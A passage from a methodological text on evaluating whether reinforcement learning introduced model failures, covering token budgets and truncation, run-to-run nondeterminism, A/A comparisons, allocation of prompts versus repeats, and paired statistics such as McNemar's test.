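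An evaluator should report both comparisons. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* shows how to do this with three sets of runs: the base model in a shared plain format, the later model in that format, and the later model in its chat format. Suppose the failure rates are 40%, 42% and 70%. The first two rates suggest that the failure is inherited, but it is much more common in the chat format, which is the one users see. The evaluator should then report that the failure is inherited in plain text and amplified in chat. If the RL run began from an SFT or DPO checkpoint, both models have usually been trained on the same chat template, which removes much of the difficulty.

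Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, briefly train every model on the test format before scoring it. They use RL on one labelled example, then RL on the benchmark questions, rewarding answers that match the model's own majority answer. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the gap nearly vanished, although models trained on a stronger model's reasoning kept an advantage.

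Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their method is useful for studying what a base model could learn to do quickly, but it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of RL because it applies RL to the baseline too. If a developer's RL run made the model familiar with a task, that familiarity is still an effect of the run.

### Whether a base model is trying to answer

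Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, argue that the problem isn't only one of settings, because a likely continuation of a text need not be correct. A textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model could continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. An extractor that takes only the letter would record a reasoning error, even though the model was not giving C as its answer.

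To show that this happens regardless of correctness, Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 pairs of short arguments. One argument in each pair had the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the valid completion is that Sam made dinner. The other had "Sam made dinner" as its second sentence, which does not imply that Ann had lunch. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with the half of the first sentence that had not been repeated. Chan and colleagues infer that the valid and invalid conclusions are both by-products of the same word pattern.

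The experiment is weaker than the argument. It included no instruction-tuned models, so it cannot show that later training removes the pattern, and a prompt ending in "Therefore," makes a conclusion likely whether or not one follows. The argument is mainly a warning against claims about ability, such as "base models cannot reason". Attributing a failure usually requires only a claim about how often a model produces a certain output under stated conditions. RL changes that rate, which is meaningful whether or not the model aims at a correct answer.

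The objection does apply to the verdict that a failure was "inherited". A base model that did not attempt the question has not shown the same failure as a finished model that attempted it and got it wrong. Chan and colleagues accept that a researcher can control for this, but they doubt that worked examples are enough, because a model may copy the examples' format or mix of answers. A more direct check is to measure the share of responses that attempt the question. If that share is low, the evaluator should report the base model's failure rate as unknown. The objection has little force for the many RL runs that start from an instruction-tuned checkpoint.

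### Declined questions

A fine-tuned model can also attempt more questions than its base model. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, warn that training for reasoning can turn "I don't know" into a confident answer. This raises the number of both right and wrong answers.

Suppose the earlier model attempts 600 of 1,000 factual questions, declines the other 400, and gets 300 right. The later model again gets 300 of those 600 right, but it also attempts 350 of the 400 that the earlier model declined and gets 70 of them right. Accuracy over all questions rises from 30% to 37%, while the number of wrong answers rises from 300 to 580. A table of flips that treats declining as wrong would count the 280 new errors among the questions that both models failed, so they would look inherited. The evaluator should record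 "declined" as a separate outcome and report accuracy on the questions that both models attempted.

In one comparison, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with RL, left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both attempted, at 34.6% against 27.5%. Among 32B Qwen models, the instruction-tuned model left 2,492 questions unanswered, a model trained by SFT on R1's reasoning left 76, and an RL model left 63. Accuracy on shared questions was about 17% for all three. The SFT model already showed nearly all of the drop in unanswered questions, so it would be a mistake to attribute the drop to RL. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT either, because the SFT model was trained from the Qwen base model, not the instruction-tuned one.

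In these counts, "not attempted" means the extractor found no answer. A response cut off by the token limit can therefore look like a refusal to answer.

### Budgets and unfinished responses

The base model and the RL model should get the same number of attempts per question and the same length limit for each attempt. Tu and colleagues criticise papers that allow the RL model several attempts and the base model only one. If a model succeeds on 40% of single attempts, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%, so two identical models would appear to differ by 58 points. When Tu and colleagues standardised the number of attempts and other settings, the RL model Open-RS3 scored 30.9% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 46.7% in the original report. Their reruns sometimes gave higher scores than the originals, so the errors do not always inflate RL results.

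Length is harder to handle because RL often changes how much a model writes. Yang measured the consequences by comparing each of 20 released RL models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with the checkpoint its RL run started from. These checkpoints all wrote out long reasoning before answering. Yang sampled eight responses per problem on 300 physics problems and on MATH-500, at token budgets from 4,000 upwards, and ran further tests on harder physics and recent competition problems.

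The method starts from the fact that a response must finish before it can be right. Let *f* be the share of responses that finish within the budget and *r* the share of finished responses that are correct. The score is *f* × *r*. With subscript 0 for the starting checkpoint and 1 for the RL model, the change in score is

*f*₁*r*₁ − *f*₀*r*₀ = (*f*₁ − *f*₀)*r*₁ + *f*₀(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

The first term on the right is *finishing* and the second is *reliability*.

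A response cut off by the token limit can be mistaken for a reasoning failure. Suppose that before RL, a model answers a physics problem in about 9,000 tokens and gets it right in seven of eight runs. RL with a limit of 24,000 tokens teaches it to check its work, and its solutions grow to about 18,000 tokens. The evaluator then tests both models with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The RL model finishes only two of its eight runs, both correct, and the grader marks the six cut-off runs wrong. The measured failure rate rises from 12.5% to 75%, so RL appears to have made the model much worse at physics.

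The split shows that the drop comes from unfinished runs. Finishing contributes (0.25 − 1) × 1 = −0.75, and reliability contributes 1 × (1 − 0.875) = +0.125, for a total change of −0.625. When the evaluator reruns the test with a limit of 24,000 tokens, the RL model finishes all eight runs and gets seven right, as before RL. The longer solutions are still a regression for anyone who has to use the 16,000-token limit, but the remedy is to shorten them or raise the limit, and further training in physics would not help.

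Yang's third part, *reach*, covers problems that one model may be unable to solve at all. Let *U* be the problems on which the starting checkpoint finishes all eight responses and gets every one wrong, and *U*′ the problems on which the RL model does so. For *n* problems in total,

reach = (1/*n*) × [Σ *s*₁(*q*) over *q* in *U* − Σ *s*₀(*q*) over *q* in *U*′],

where *s*₀(*q*) and *s*₁(*q*) are the two models' scores on problem *q*. The subtraction matters because eight attempts can miss a problem that a model solves occasionally, and this happens to both models. Yang calculates finishing and reliability on the problems outside *U*, then adds the subtracted sum back to reliability so that the three parts equal the whole change.

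The table shows physics results for six of the models, in percentage points. Each model's token budget is at or near the limit used in its RL training. Small mismatches in the totals are due to rounding.

| RL model | Token budget | Responses finished, before → after (%) | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 8,000 | 45 → 99 | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0 | +17.8 |
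| JustRL-DeepSeek | 16,000 | 82 → 98 | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +9.2 |
| DeepMath | 24,000 | 94 → 99 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +8.4 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 24,000 | 98 → 97 | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |
| QuestA | 24,000 | 98 → 81 | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Polaris-1.7B | 48,000 | 99 → 90 | −2.7 | +2.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

ProRL v2's entire gain came from finishing more answers within the token budget. This was the usual pattern at tight budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where differences in finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score across models, whether gain or loss. The starting checkpoints recovered much of the difference when given a larger budget. On problems where the RL models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the checkpoints scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the checkpoints' score on those problems rose to 80%.

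In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting checkpoint already finished at least 93% of its physics responses within the limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing more responses added only 0.2 points. Part of this gain may come from format. In a sample of 40 problems where the RL model was right more often, 12 showed a difference only in the form of the answer or in its grading. In 26 others, a language model identified a decisive step. All 26 steps also appeared in the starting checkpoint's responses, though its wrong solutions often did not carry them through.

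ProRL v2's fall in reliability is also misleading, because the problems it newly finished were harder than the rest and lowered its accuracy. On problems that both models nearly always finished, its reliability rose by 2.3 points. An evaluator who sees reliability fall should make this comparison before concluding that RL damaged the model's reasoning.

Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and the starting checkpoint was wrong in substance every time on just five of them. It found the answer to most of the others when sampled again. Yang also did a small RL run with an 8B model, and the improvement on new problems again came from finishing. Giving the model the physical set-up of hard problems during training, for example as a hint, did not clearly help more than ordinary RL on new problems.

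The low figure for reach depends partly on its definition. If none of the starting checkpoint's eight responses solved a problem but at least one was unfinished, Yang does not count the problem as unsolved. Counting such problems would raise ProRL v2's reach from about zero to 6.7 points. All 20 models also began from checkpoints that already reasoned at length, so the results are weak evidence about RL on an ordinary base model. Yang examined only one pair consisting of an ordinary base model and its RL successor, and length mattered there too. With a 2,000-token limit, Qwen2.5-7B finished 98% of its responses, while its successor, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, finished only 65%.

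Yang recommends reporting the share of finished responses beside every score, and comparing models at or above the token limit used in RL training. At 16,000 tokens, QuestA and two Polaris models scored below their starting checkpoints on physics, but they no longer did at their own training limits. A loss can persist even at the training limit, where QuestA still scored 7 points lower on MATH-500 although its reliability there had risen.

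Even with enough tokens, an apparent regression may come from too few attempts. On the harder physics problems, Yang found 289 cases in which the starting checkpoint succeeded at least once in eight attempts and the RL model never did. Given up to 24 more attempts, the RL model solved 187 of them. In another 70, the starting checkpoint succeeded again and the RL model still failed, so those are the cases worth investigating as failures that RL may have introduced.

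## Telling a changed model from a flaky test

When the starting checkpoint passes a prompt and the RL model fails it, the cause may be just variation between runs. Software engineers have the same problem with flaky tests, which can pass or fail on unchanged code. Some of their remedies help evaluators, but others would hide the failures evaluators are looking for.

### How software teams handle flaky tests

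Micco (2016) reports in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that about 1.5% of test runs at Google gave a flaky result. Even at that low rate, 84% of the changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test.

The simplest remedy is to run the test again. Google let developers mark a test as flaky, so that it counted as failed only after three failures in a row. Google also quarantined the worst tests, using a tool that removed them from the set that can block a release and filed a bug report. Micco concedes that quarantine can hide a real bug.

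A slower remedy is to look for the cause of the flakiness. *De-Flake Your Tests* (Ziftci and Cavalcanti, 2020) describes a tool that runs a flaky test 50 times, records which lines of code each run executes, and reports the first point where a failing run diverges from the passing ones. On 83 flaky tests that developers had already fixed, the reports pointed to the fix in 82% of cases.

Reruns are the most dangerous of these remedies for a language model. Suppose a prompt passes if any of three runs passes. A model that fails 20% of individual runs will still pass under this rule 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). If RL raised the failure rate from 2% to 20%, the test would almost never detect the change, but users, who normally see one response, would see the failure ten times as often.

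In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) show how much an agent's results can vary between attempts at the same tasks. They ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five.

Engineers at Google warn that if the randomness is in the product and not in the test, ignoring a flaky test means ignoring a bug. With language models, the randomness is normally in the model itself.

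Quarantine would also discard too many tests. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one unchanged coding agent on 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and sometimes passed and sometimes failed the other 16. Quarantining those 16 would remove half the suite. The overall score still varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

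Searching for the cause of a flaky result is harmless but less useful than it is in software. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of one model on a task in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one proposed searching for a particular class and the other proposed checking the source code. The first run put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and succeeded. Both wordings were reasonable, so finding where the runs diverged revealed nothing to fix.

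### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of varying answers is sampling, the random choice of each token. A second is rounding, which computers do after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of its additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is the main reason hosted models give varying answers even without random sampling, since the batch size depends on how busy the server is.

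The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the responses can become very different.

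When a test lets a model use tools, its results also vary with the environment in which the tools run. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) lists network availability, computing resources and the installation of other software packages as causes of flaky results. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six different allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allocations. Some extra resources mainly prevented spurious failures, but even larger allocations helped the agents solve tasks they could not solve before. Because the allocation affects what the test measures, the base and fine-tuned models need the same one.

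Sometimes the environment does not work at all. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* attributes to infrastructure problems. In a before/after comparison, the evaluator should record a crashed environment separately from a failed task and drop the same tasks for both models. Rerunning a crashed task is legitimate if the crash had nothing to do with the model. If the model's program caused the crash by using up all the memory, the crash is a result and should stay in the data.

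Results can vary between runs even in a perfectly stable environment. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, although the software started in the same state each time.

The last source is the grader, when it is a language model. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to pick the better response in each of 29 pairs, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict for that pair. The test was hard because both responses in each pair were good. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the responses, which probably caused some of the disagreement.

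Other results support that reading. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), individual verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, one of Yagubyan's judges, matched its majority verdict 97.5% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, but swapping the two responses changed its verdict on 12.7% of items. *Rating Roulette* (2025), however, reports that a Qwen 3 model gave the same judgement in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. Because published figures differ this much, evaluators have to measure the consistency of the grader they are using.

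### What temperature zero leaves in place

Setting the temperature to 0 removes random sampling, because the model then always picks its most probable token. Results can still vary because of rounding differences, the environment and the grader.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab replaced the parts of the software whose results depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

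These differences can affect scores as well as wording. Yuan and colleagues tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one 7B reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, it was zero. Nine points is fewer than three of AIME's 30 problems, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points in BF16. Reasoning models write long responses with many near-ties between tokens, so RL that lengthens a model's reasoning could make its scores noisier, even at temperature 0.

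Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce variation between runs of coding agents. One agent's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs.

Even a repeatable test at temperature 0 would follow only one path through the model's possible responses. Suppose the correctness of a response depends on a single token, and the probability of the correct token falls from 51% before RL to 49% after it. At temperature 0, the model goes from always right to always wrong, although its failure rate at temperature 1 has risen by only two percentage points. If the probability instead falls from 95% to 55%, the test at temperature 0 shows no change, although the failure rate at temperature 1 has risen from 5% to 45%.

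The single path taken at temperature 0 can also be unrepresentative across the whole test set. DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 with one set of tools and 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who wants to know how often users will meet a failure should sample at the temperature used in deployment. Yuan and colleagues also recommend random sampling with several runs, and FP32 for anyone who can do only one run at temperature 0.

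### Two identical models and 160 regressions

Suppose an evaluator compares two models by running each once on 1,000 prompts. The evaluator doesn't know that the models are identical and that each has a 0.2 probability of failing any given prompt. The expected results are as follows.

| | Second model passes | Second model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model passes | 640 | 160 | 800 |
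| First model fails | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Although nothing has changed, 160 failures look new and 160 others look fixed. The failures that look new make up 80% of the second model's 200 failures.

In general, let *f* be the failure rate on a prompt. In two runs of the same model, the chance of a pass followed by a failure is (1 − *f*) × *f*. The expected number of negative flips is therefore

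Σ *f*(1 − *f*), summed over all prompts,

and the expected number of positive flips is the same. Dividing by Σ *f*, the expected number of failures, gives the share of failures that look new. If every prompt has the same failure rate, the share is 1 − *f*, so with a failure rate of 2%, about 98% of failures would look new. Rare failures are the ones most likely to be blamed on RL by mistake.

The average failure rate doesn't determine the number of flips. If 200 prompts always fail and 800 never do, the average is still 20% but there are no flips. If 100 always fail, 200 fail half the time and 700 never fail, the average is also 20%, but there are 50 flips in each direction. The relative negative flip rate doesn't correct for this. In the table it is 100%, which would normally mean that the second model's errors are unrelated to the first's.

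### How large the noise is in practice

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this kind of noise by running nine reasoning models 20 times each with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the sequence of random choices. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, and by up to 13 points on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, where one problem is worth 2.5.

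The paper describes these as standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, which cannot be right for the larger values. With 30 independent problems, the standard deviation of a score is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The larger figures are probably gaps between the best and worst runs. In the paper's results table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averages 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

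These figures also give a rough count of the flips to expect. If results on different prompts are independent, the variance of a score on *n* prompts is Σ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*², so multiplying the squared standard deviation by *n*² gives the expected number of negative flips. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B this is 0.048² × 900, or about two problems out of 30. For the coding agent that solved 34.4% of 500 tasks, the standard deviation of 1.5 points implies about 56 flips in each direction. Roughly a third of the 172 or so tasks it solved in one run would therefore look like regressions in the next. Ten runs give only a loose estimate of a standard deviation, so the true number of flips could easily be half or double the estimate.

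One run on a small test is so unreliable that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten. They also show that the gains reported for several RL models all fall within the spread of their starting model's scores. That comparison is fair for a gain measured in one run, but too strict for an average of ten. The RL model DeepScaleR averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024, 8.3 points above the starting model. The standard error of that difference is √((6.6² + 4.8²)/10), or 2.6 points, so the gain is more than three times the standard error. Hochlehnert and colleagues also accept this improvement as real. Open-RS1, by contrast, gained 0.2 points.

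They also ran the same models on five computing clusters and found gaps of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. Seed noise probably explains part of these gaps too. If the standard deviation of one run is 5 points and each cluster's score is an average of ten runs, the highest and lowest of the five scores will typically differ by about 4 points by chance.

Ten runs may still be too few when the real difference is small. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of a coding agent and a model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. When they compared pairings using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

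### Starting with an A/A comparison

An A/A comparison is the most direct way to measure how many flips noise produces. The evaluator runs the same model twice on the whole suite and compares the results as if they came from different models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises measuring the spread locally, because figures from one benchmark do not carry over to other tasks, models and conditions.

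Suppose the starting checkpoint shows 158 negative flips in an A/A comparison against itself and 171 against the RL model. The 171 flips are about what noise alone would produce. If the A/A comparison gives very unequal counts in the two directions, say 158 negative flips and 90 positive ones, something in the test changed between the two sets of runs, and the evaluator should find it before testing another model. An A/A comparison of the RL model is also useful, because that model may be noisier than the starting checkpoint.

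The two halves of an A/A comparison should differ in whatever ways the real comparison will. If the evaluator plans to test one model on Monday and the other on Tuesday on different machines, two back-to-back runs on one machine will understate the noise. Running both models on the same machines in a random order is better. This may not be enough with a hosted model, because providers can replace the model behind a name without notice, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. Repeating some of the first runs at the end helps reveal such a change.

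### Repeating the runs and the grading

The next step is several runs per prompt for both models. If a model fails *c* of *K* runs, the share *c*/*K* estimates its failure rate, and

*c*(*K* − *c*) / (*K*(*K* − 1))

estimates *f*(1 − *f*). With one failure in five runs, for example, this gives 4/20, or 0.2. There are 20 ways to pick a first and a second run from the five, and in four of them a pass comes before a failure. Adding up the estimates over all prompts gives the expected number of flips without a separate A/A comparison, provided the runs cover the same range of conditions.

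Repeats can also reveal changes that flip counts miss. Suppose the starting checkpoint fails each of 1,000 prompts 20% of the time, and RL lowers the rate to 0% on half of them and raises it to 40% on the rest. With one run per prompt for each model, the expected count is 160 flips in each direction, the same as if RL had changed nothing. With ten runs per prompt, the RL model never fails on half the prompts and fails about four times in ten on the others. Without repeats, the evaluator could detect this only by labelling the two halves as separate groups beforehand.

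The evaluator should not save money by rerunning only the RL model on its apparent regressions. In the example of two identical models, 160 prompts look like regressions after one run. If the evaluator reruns the second model on them, about 32 will fail again, and about six of those will fail a third time. These would look like confirmed regressions, but the first model would fail just as often if it were rerun on the same prompts. A sound check discards the original results and runs both models afresh on the 160 prompts, where each should fail about 32. The same noise makes it harder to judge single prompts and to find the checkpoint where a failure began.

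The evaluator should also grade the same stored responses twice, so that only the grading can vary. Suppose the grader changes its verdict on 50 of 1,000 responses. Grading alone then accounts for about 25 flips in each direction. If the A/A comparison found 30 in each direction, the evaluator should improve the grader or average several gradings before running the model more times. If it found 160 in each direction, most of the noise comes from something other than grading.

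*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, did this check by sampling 200 responses per task and grading them ten times on each measure. The uncertainty was small compared with the gap between good and bad models, but about as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other. In Yagubyan's tests, a majority vote needed 11 gradings on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 gradings.

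Repeating the grading detects only random error. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores in 97.3% of repeated gradings, but on mathematics its scores barely correlated with human ratings (0.026). The evaluator still has to compare a sample of the grader's verdicts with careful human ones.

### More prompts or more repeats

With a fixed budget, an evaluator must choose between testing more prompts and running each prompt more times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise that affect this choice. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same prompt, and repeated runs reduce it. Data noise comes from the choice of prompts, since RL may have changed the model more on some than on others, and only testing more prompts reduces it.

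Let *P* be the average over prompts of *f*₀(1 − *f*₀) + *f*₁(1 − *f*₁), where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the failure rates before and after RL. Let *D* be the variance across prompts of the change, *f*₁ − *f*₀. With *N* prompts and *K* runs of each model per prompt, the standard error of the average change is

√((*D* + *P*/*K*) / *N*).

In the example where RL helped on half the prompts and hurt on the rest, *D* is 0.04 and *P* is 0.28. The table shows four ways to allocate 5,000 runs per model.

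| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.14 |

For estimating the average change, running a new prompt is always at least as useful as repeating an old one. But new prompts usually take more work, because someone has to write each one and check its grading, while a repeat takes only computing time. Running each of 1,000 prompts five times instead of once lowers the standard error from 1.79 points to 0.98. Repeats are also the only way to estimate the failure rate on a particular prompt.

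Wang's measurements suggest that repeated runs are especially useful for comparing closely related models. Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise across many benchmarks. In one SWE-bench Verified comparison of two training runs from the same checkpoint, the standard error from prediction noise was about six times that from data noise. Averaging 36 evaluation runs per task would cut the total standard error in that comparison to about a quarter of its single-run value.

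The number of repeats needed depends on the smallest change that matters. Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five trials per task for its public ranking, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). For a 500-task benchmark with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference with 80% probability takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Their calculation covers only prediction noise, so it applies only to those 500 tasks. A conclusion about coding tasks in general would also need more tasks.

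## Paired statistics for a whole test set

Noise makes single flips hard to interpret, but the balance of flips over a whole suite can still show whether the failure rate changed. Suppose an evaluator runs the starting checkpoint and the RL model once each on the same 500 prompts and gets these hypothetical results.

| | RL model passes | RL model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint passes | 356 | 54 | 410 |
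| Starting checkpoint fails | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 386 | 114 | 500 |

The failure rate rose by 4.8 percentage points, from 18.0% to 22.8%. Whether chance could plausibly explain the rise depends on how the evaluator analyses the table.

### Why both models should get the same prompts

A sample with many hard prompts raises any model's failure rate, so if each model had its own sample, the RL model might look worse only because its prompts were harder. When both models answer the same prompts, a hard prompt tends to make both more likely to fail, and its difficulty largely cancels when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other.

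An unpaired test ignores this. It adds the variances of the two failure rates, which gives a standard error of

√((0.18 × 0.82 + 0.228 × 0.772) / 500) = 2.54 points.

The rise is 1.89 standard errors, so p is about 0.06, and the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 9.8 points. The rise is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

For a paired analysis, the evaluator scores each prompt +1 if only the RL model fails, −1 if only the starting checkpoint fails, and 0 otherwise. The average score is (54 − 30)/500, again 4.8 points, but the standard error is now

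√((84/500 − 0.048²) / 500) = 1.82 points.

The 95% interval is 4.8 ± 1.96 × 1.82, or about 1.2 to 8.4 points, which excludes zero. The paired interval is narrower than an unpaired one because the models tend to fail the same prompts. Both models fail 60 prompts, compared with about 21 (90 × 114/500) expected if their failures were independent. An unpaired test would need nearly twice as many prompts to be as precise.

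Published evaluations often leave out such calculations. Much of the recent advice on them builds on *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which brought these methods over from other experimental sciences and recommended paired differences wherever two models answer the same questions. Pairing requires the evaluator to store each result with its prompt's identifier. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept its individual results but did not link them across conditions. That ruled out a paired test, and the paper calls one of its equivalence findings only "suggestive".

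### McNemar's test

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for tables like this one in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs, the prompts on which exactly one of the two models fails. There are 84 of them here. If both models had the same overall failure rate, a discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 84 tosses we expect 42 heads, with a standard deviation of √84/2, or 4.58. The observed 54 is 2.62 standard deviations above 42. Squaring that number gives McNemar's statistic, which the evaluator can also calculate directly from the two counts:

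(54 − 30)² / (54 + 30) = 576/84 = 6.86.

The p-value is about 0.009, so chance would produce an imbalance this large, in either direction, about once in 110 tests. The other 416 prompts do not affect the statistic, but they count toward the total when the change is expressed as a share of all prompts.

The p-value is approximate because it replaces the coin-toss distribution with a smooth curve. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a common correction that subtracts 1 from the difference between the counts before squaring, which here gives a statistic of 6.30 and a p-value of 0.012, close to the exact coin-toss calculation. The choice between the approximate and exact calculations matters more in a small group of prompts. If a group has five discordant pairs and only the RL model fails in all five, the uncorrected statistic is 5 and p is about 0.025, but the exact probability is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625.

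Intervals have the same weakness. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests with known true rates. For one model on 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. In paired comparisons on small test sets, standard and bootstrap intervals were too narrow. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad prior distribution and update it with the results. Their main simulations favour this method because the true rates are drawn from the prior it assumes. When they changed the simulated rates, however, Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones. The choice of interval can change the conclusion with 30 prompts but matters little with 500.

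In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied McNemar's test to compressed models, whose weights or calculations use fewer bits. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct flipped on nearly the same share of about 25,000 prompts, 8.7% and 9.0%. The flips cancelled almost exactly in one version, but accuracy fell by 0.79 points in the other (p = 0.00002). The number of flips was therefore a poor guide to whether the model had got worse.

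Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which checks only for harm and halves the p-value when the model gets worse. This suits compression, which developers don't expect to improve a model. RL could raise or lower a failure rate, so the evaluator should use a two-sided test unless they recorded a reason beforehand to look only for a rise.

### Why 54 is not the number of introduced failures

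A significant result shows that the overall failure rate rose, but not that RL introduced the 54 failures in the upper right of the table, because three different effects of RL would produce the same table on average.

| What happened | Prompts with an introduced failure | Standard error, one run each (points) | Standard error, five runs each (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL broke 54 prompts and fixed 30, and neither model's answers vary | 54 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
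| RL broke 24 prompts, and noise caused 30 flips in each direction | 24 | 1.82 | 1.18 |
| RL raised the failure rate from 50% to 64% on 168 prompts | 0 | 1.82 | 0.86 |

In the last row, six other prompts always fail and 326 never do. The starting checkpoint already failed half the time on every prompt that RL made worse, so RL only amplified existing failures. The net rise of 24 estimates how many extra failures to expect in each run of the 500 prompts, not how many failures RL introduced.

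### Analysing repeated runs

Repeated runs help tell these cases apart. With five runs per prompt, the evaluator calculates each model's share of failures on each prompt and subtracts the starting checkpoint's share from the RL model's. If the starting checkpoint fails one run in five and the RL model fails three, the difference is +0.4. The average of the 500 differences estimates the change in failure rate, and their standard deviation divided by √500 gives its standard error.

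The evaluator should not treat the 2,500 runs of each model as separate prompts. If each model always gave the same answer to a given prompt, as in the first row, the extra runs would add no information, but counting them as separate prompts would shrink the standard error from 1.82 to 0.81 points.

Pairing and averaging can make it much easier to detect a difference between two closely related models. In Wang's SWE-bench Verified comparison of two training runs from one checkpoint, an unpaired analysis could not detect a difference between the runs. A paired analysis put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5. The 3.5 figure describes a short stretch of training rather than a single checkpoint, since the weights changed a little between checkpoints.

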